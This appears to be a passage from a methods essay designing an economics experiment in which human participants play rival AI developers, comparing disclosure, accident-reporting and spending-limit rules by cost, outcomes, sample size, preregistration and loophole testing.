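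A computer randomly assigns each group to one of four conditions, or arms. All four arms run in every session, so the date can't explain a difference between them. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) also describes sorting participants into blocks, for example by country, and randomising within each block, which reduces the random variation in the comparison.

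### What changes under each rule

| Arm | What a company must do | Who learns about it | What an audit can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | Nobody, unless the company volunteers a statement | Nothing |
| Disclosure | Publish how it divided its budget after every round | The rival and the bystander | A false statement |
| Reporting | Tell the regulator about every accident, then put at least 5 tokens into safety in the next round | The regulator only | A hidden accident |
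| Spending limit | Put no more than 5 tokens into speed | The regulator, if it audits the company | Speed spending above the limit |

Under each of the three rules, the computer audits a company in a quarter of rounds and fines it 20 tokens for a breach, so breaking a rule in one round costs 5 tokens on average. Cutting speed spending from 10 tokens to 5 for one round costs a company about 4 tokens, counting its lower chance of winning the prize. A company that cares only about average earnings should therefore obey the limit and report its accidents. Under the disclosure rule, lying raises a company's average earnings only if it expects telling the truth to lead to a boycott more than half the time.

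The computer plays the regulator here to keep the arms comparable. A later version could use real safety inspectors, who might ignore some reports.

### A strict limit against a weak disclosure duty

Even with equal audits and fines, the comparison could be unfair if one rule is stricter than another. A limit of 5 tokens, for example, might do better than a duty to publish one statement at the end of the race because it is stricter, not because limits work better than disclosure.

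The table gives hypothetical results for two versions of each rule. The cost is the average fall in a company's earnings compared with the no-rule arm. The prize doesn't affect this average, because one of the two companies always wins it.

| Rule | Cost per company per race | Reduction in unsafe tokens per round |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure once, at the end | 2 | 0.3 |
| Disclosure after every round | 10 | 1.5 |
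| Limit of 8 tokens | 4 | 0.5 |
| Limit of 5 tokens | 16 | 2.5 |

An experimenter who tested only the first and last rows would conclude that limits work far better than disclosure, while one who tested only the middle two would conclude the opposite.

One remedy is to compare the rules at the same cost to companies. A cost of 10 tokens is halfway between the costs of the two limits. If a limit's effect rises in a straight line with its cost, a limit costing 10 tokens would remove 1.5 unsafe tokens, the same number as disclosure after every round.

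McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021), in *Cash versus Kind*, used this approach to compare a child nutrition programme with cash payments in 248 Rwandan villages. They didn't know in advance exactly what either would cost, so they randomly varied the payments around the programme's expected cost and gave some villages a much larger amount. This let them estimate what cash would have achieved at the programme's actual cost. At $124 per household, neither the programme nor cash improved the main measures of child health and nutrition within a year, although cash raised household consumption more. A payment of $517 modestly improved diets and children's growth. If the researchers had tested only the larger payment, cash would have looked better for children than the programme, mainly because more money was spent.

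An AI experiment could similarly vary the limit across groups in the spending-limit arm, setting it at 5, 6, 7 or 8 tokens. The rules could then be compared at equal cost without adding another arm. Dividing each rule's benefit by its cost measures efficiency instead. In Rwanda, the smallest payments gave the most benefit per dollar on four of five main outcomes, but a rule that costs very little can look efficient and still prevent few accidents.

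The rules should also be compared with each other, not only with no rule. In a later study of job training, *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2022), McIntosh and Zeitlin found that the training increased working hours, savings and well-being, but cash grants of equal cost improved all of these and also raised income and consumption. A disclosure rule could likewise do better than no rule but worse than another rule.

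The other remedy is to test every rule at two strengths, as in the table. List and colleagues show that two extreme strengths give the most precise estimate if the effect follows a straight line, but detecting a curve requires a third strength in between. Spending limits probably need to be tested at three strengths, because in Che and Gale's model a mild limit increases total spending and a strict one reduces it.

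### Which outcomes matter, and how much?

The researchers should record at least five outcomes: unsafe tokens, accidents, progress, compliance and cost. Unsafe tokens are the best main outcome because accidents depend partly on luck. For example, a company that spends 7.5 tokens per round on speed has about a one-in-four chance of finishing an average race without an accident.

A rule can do well on one outcome and badly on another. Suppose companies spend an average of 7.5 tokens on speed with no rule, 7 with reporting, 6 with disclosure and 5 with a limit. The score in the next table is the number of steps the two companies take, minus a weight times the number of accidents. A weight of 30 means that preventing one accident is worth giving up 30 steps.

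| Arm | Steps per race | Accidents per race | Score, weight 25 | Score, weight 30 | Score, weight 35 | Score, weight 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 135 | 2.53 | **72** | 59 | 46 | 34 |
| Reporting | 126 | 2.21 | 71 | **60** | 49 | 38 |
| Disclosure | 108 | 1.62 | 68 | 59 | **51** | 43 |
| Spending limit | 90 | 1.13 | 62 | 56 | 50 | **45** |

Each of the four arms comes first at one of these weights, although the participants' behaviour is the same at every weight. The weight is a judgement about how much progress to give up for safety, and an experiment can't settle it. If the researchers ranked the rules by everyone's total earnings, they would be using a weight of 40 without saying so, because a step earns 1 token and an accident destroys 40. Their choice of damage would then have determined that the limit came first. It would be better to publish each outcome separately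 and show where the ranking changes, so that legislators can apply their own weights, including weights for audits and paperwork.

Another option is to set minimum standards. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes how the music company Spotify tests changes to its product. At least one "success" outcome must improve, and no "guardrail" outcome may become unacceptably worse. Similarly, a government could require a rule to reduce unsafe tokens without cutting progress by more than a fifth. But each extra guardrail raises the chance of rejecting a good rule by accident. A good rule with a 90 percent chance of passing each of three independent guardrails has only a 73 percent chance of passing all three.

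### How many people would it need?

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, which researchers usually express in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.33 standard deviations is close to the two largest differences between groups in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. If the standard deviation is 1.5 unsafe tokens, this effect is about half a token per round, the same as the reduction from reporting in the example above.

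List and colleagues give the number of people needed in each arm as

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, m is the number of people in a group, and ρ is the correlation between their behaviour. The values z₁ and z₂ come from standard statistical tables. z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on the test's power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

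1. **One comparison.** With the usual 5 percent significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. If participants acted independently, each arm would need 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.33², or about 144 people.
2. **Six comparisons.** Four arms make six pairs of arms. If the tests were independent and none of the rules had any effect, there would be a 26 percent chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 5 percent by six, which gives a threshold of 0.83 percent for each test. That raises z₁ to 2.64 and the number per arm to about 222.
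3. **Rivals who influence each other.** Two companies in the same race are likely to behave alike. With a correlation of 0.3, the number must be 1.3 times as large, or about 290 per arm.
4. **Dropouts.** Four arms of 290 make 1,160 people. If 72 percent of recruits finish, as in the 2026 experiment, the researchers must recruit about 1,600.

These numbers cover only the people who play companies. Each pair also needs a bystander, which adds 580 participants, or about 800 recruits. The researchers could save money by replacing the bystanders with a donation to charity that shrinks after each accident, but then no member of the public could act on what the companies disclosed.

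Larger groups need more people because each extra member provides less new information. With a correlation of 0.3, a pair is worth about 1.5 independent people, and a group of eight is worth only 2.6. Races between four companies would therefore need about 420 people per arm, and races between eight would need about 690. List and colleagues give an example with a correlation of 0.1 and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A thousand people per arm give 75 percent power in 50 groups of 20, but only 45 percent in 20 groups of 50. (Their text swaps the two percentages, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

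The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and it may differ between arms. In the 2026 experiment, winners and losers of the same race tended to make similar choices, and more so when the risk was higher. Seeing each other's published figures could also make their choices more alike. *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials* (2026) describes equal numbers in each arm as a convention and notes that correlations can differ considerably between arms. If the correlation were 0.6 under disclosure and 0.3 with no rule, the best comparison of the two would put about 11 percent more people in the disclosure arm than in the no-rule arm.

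The effect size is even less certain. The 0.33 comes from comparisons with a group that Fernández Domingos and Han added after preregistration, while the comparison they had planned gave an effect of almost zero. If the true effect were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people. Testing each rule at two strengths would also take more people, because seven arms make 21 pairs to compare. The researchers would then need about 360 people per arm and 3,500 recruits, not counting bystanders.

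### Wording and practice

In the 2026 experiment, the labels "SAFE" and "UNSAFE" may have encouraged some people to be careful, while "technological supremacy" may have encouraged others to compete. Mentioning AI could also lead participants to act on opinions they formed from the news. Neutral labels such as "Project A" and "Project B" avoid these effects, but participants might then ignore concerns that matter to real developers.

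The researchers could use AI wording for half the groups in each arm and neutral wording for the rest, and still use everyone to compare the rules. But they would need about four times as many people to test whether the wording changes a rule's effect, assuming the change is as large as the effect itself.

Participants also need practice, so they could play three races against the same rival, with only the last two used in the analysis. A fixed rival is realistic because real developers face the same competitors repeatedly. Changing rivals after each race would prevent grudges, but everyone who met would then belong to one larger group, which would lose information as described above. The computer should choose the length of each race in advance and use the same lengths in all four arms.

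If everyone played under all four rules, the experiment would need fewer people, because each person could be compared with themselves. But List and colleagues warn that one treatment may affect how people respond to the next. For example, a participant who has just played under a limit of 5 tokens might keep treating 5 as normal after the limit is removed.

### Paying people to find loopholes

Before the main experiment, the researchers could give the draft rules to a separate group of participants and pay them for finding ways a company could earn more without being fined. Each rule should get the same number of people and the same amount of time, or the least-studied rule will look the most secure.

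The researchers could then add each rule's most profitable loophole to the main game for a random half of the groups in that rule's arm. Under the spending limit, a company might pay a partner to do speed work that doesn't count. Under disclosure, it might publish an average that conceals its riskiest rounds, and under reporting, it might avoid checking whether it had caused an accident. If all three loopholes cost the same to use, comparing the two halves of each arm would show how much protection the rule loses. But estimates for half an arm would be less precise, so the researchers should recruit more people if this is one of their main questions.

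### Preregistration and forecasts

The preregistration should state the main outcome, the six comparisons, which races to analyse, which people to exclude and when recruitment will stop. List and colleagues describe the temptation to add participants when a result narrowly misses significance, for instance with a p-value of 0.06. Adding them makes a false positive more likely. Researchers who want to look at the data early can plan those looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold for each one.

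Naming one main outcome also keeps the experiment smaller. Two main outcomes would require 12 tests, and each arm would need about 330 people instead of 290. Schultzberg points out that guardrails don't add to the correction for multiple tests, because a rule has to pass every guardrail, so adding one can't make approval easier.

Before collecting data, the researchers should also ask experts, such as economists, regulators and AI company staff, to predict the average number of unsafe tokens in each arm. Many people will say they expected the results once they are known, and written forecasts would show whether they did. If most experts predicted that disclosure would remove 1.5 tokens and it removed 0.3, legislators would have good reason to reconsider their assumptions.

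The forecasters should also estimate how much less likely a rule is to work on real companies if it fails in the game. Otherwise, a supporter of disclosure could call the experiment realistic if disclosure won but dismiss it as a game if disclosure lost.

Finally, the plan should include a replication with professionals. List and colleagues criticise the common habit of putting 30 people in each arm, which is enough to detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If 30 professionals per arm played in pairs with the same correlation of 0.3, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.8 standard deviations, even with only two arms. A replication of this size could confirm a large effect, such as the 1.5 tokens in the disclosure example, but not an effect of half a token.

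### What would count against each rule?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a rule is useless, because the experiment may have been too small. List and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the researchers first decide how small an effect must be not to matter. If they choose half a token, they can conclude that disclosure has no worthwhile effect when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With 290 people per arm, they would reach this conclusion more than 90 percent of the time if disclosure had no effect.

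Disclosure would look even worse if unsafe spending rose after companies learned that they were level with their rivals. Frequent false statements would also count against disclosure, because most regulators probably could not match an audit rate of one in four.

The most damaging result for the reporting rule would be many reports with no fall in accidents, because the regulator would know more but the bystander would be no safer. If companies hid most of their accidents even though reporting was cheaper on average, the rule would fail at its more basic task of informing the regulator.

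The spending limit needs a harder test. A limit of 5 tokens removes unsafe tokens almost by definition, so a fall in unsafe tokens is weak evidence for the limit. To pass, the limit should also reduce accidents when companies can use a loophole, and it should do better than disclosure at the same cost.

The game also favours the limit by giving companies only two ways to spend their budget, so every token taken from speed goes into safety. In a second version, companies could keep part of their budget, and the risk of an accident would depend only on how much they spent on safety. A company that put 5 tokens into speed and none into safety would be as dangerous as one that put all 10 into speed, but would make half the progress. If many participants did this, the limit would slow the race without making it safer.
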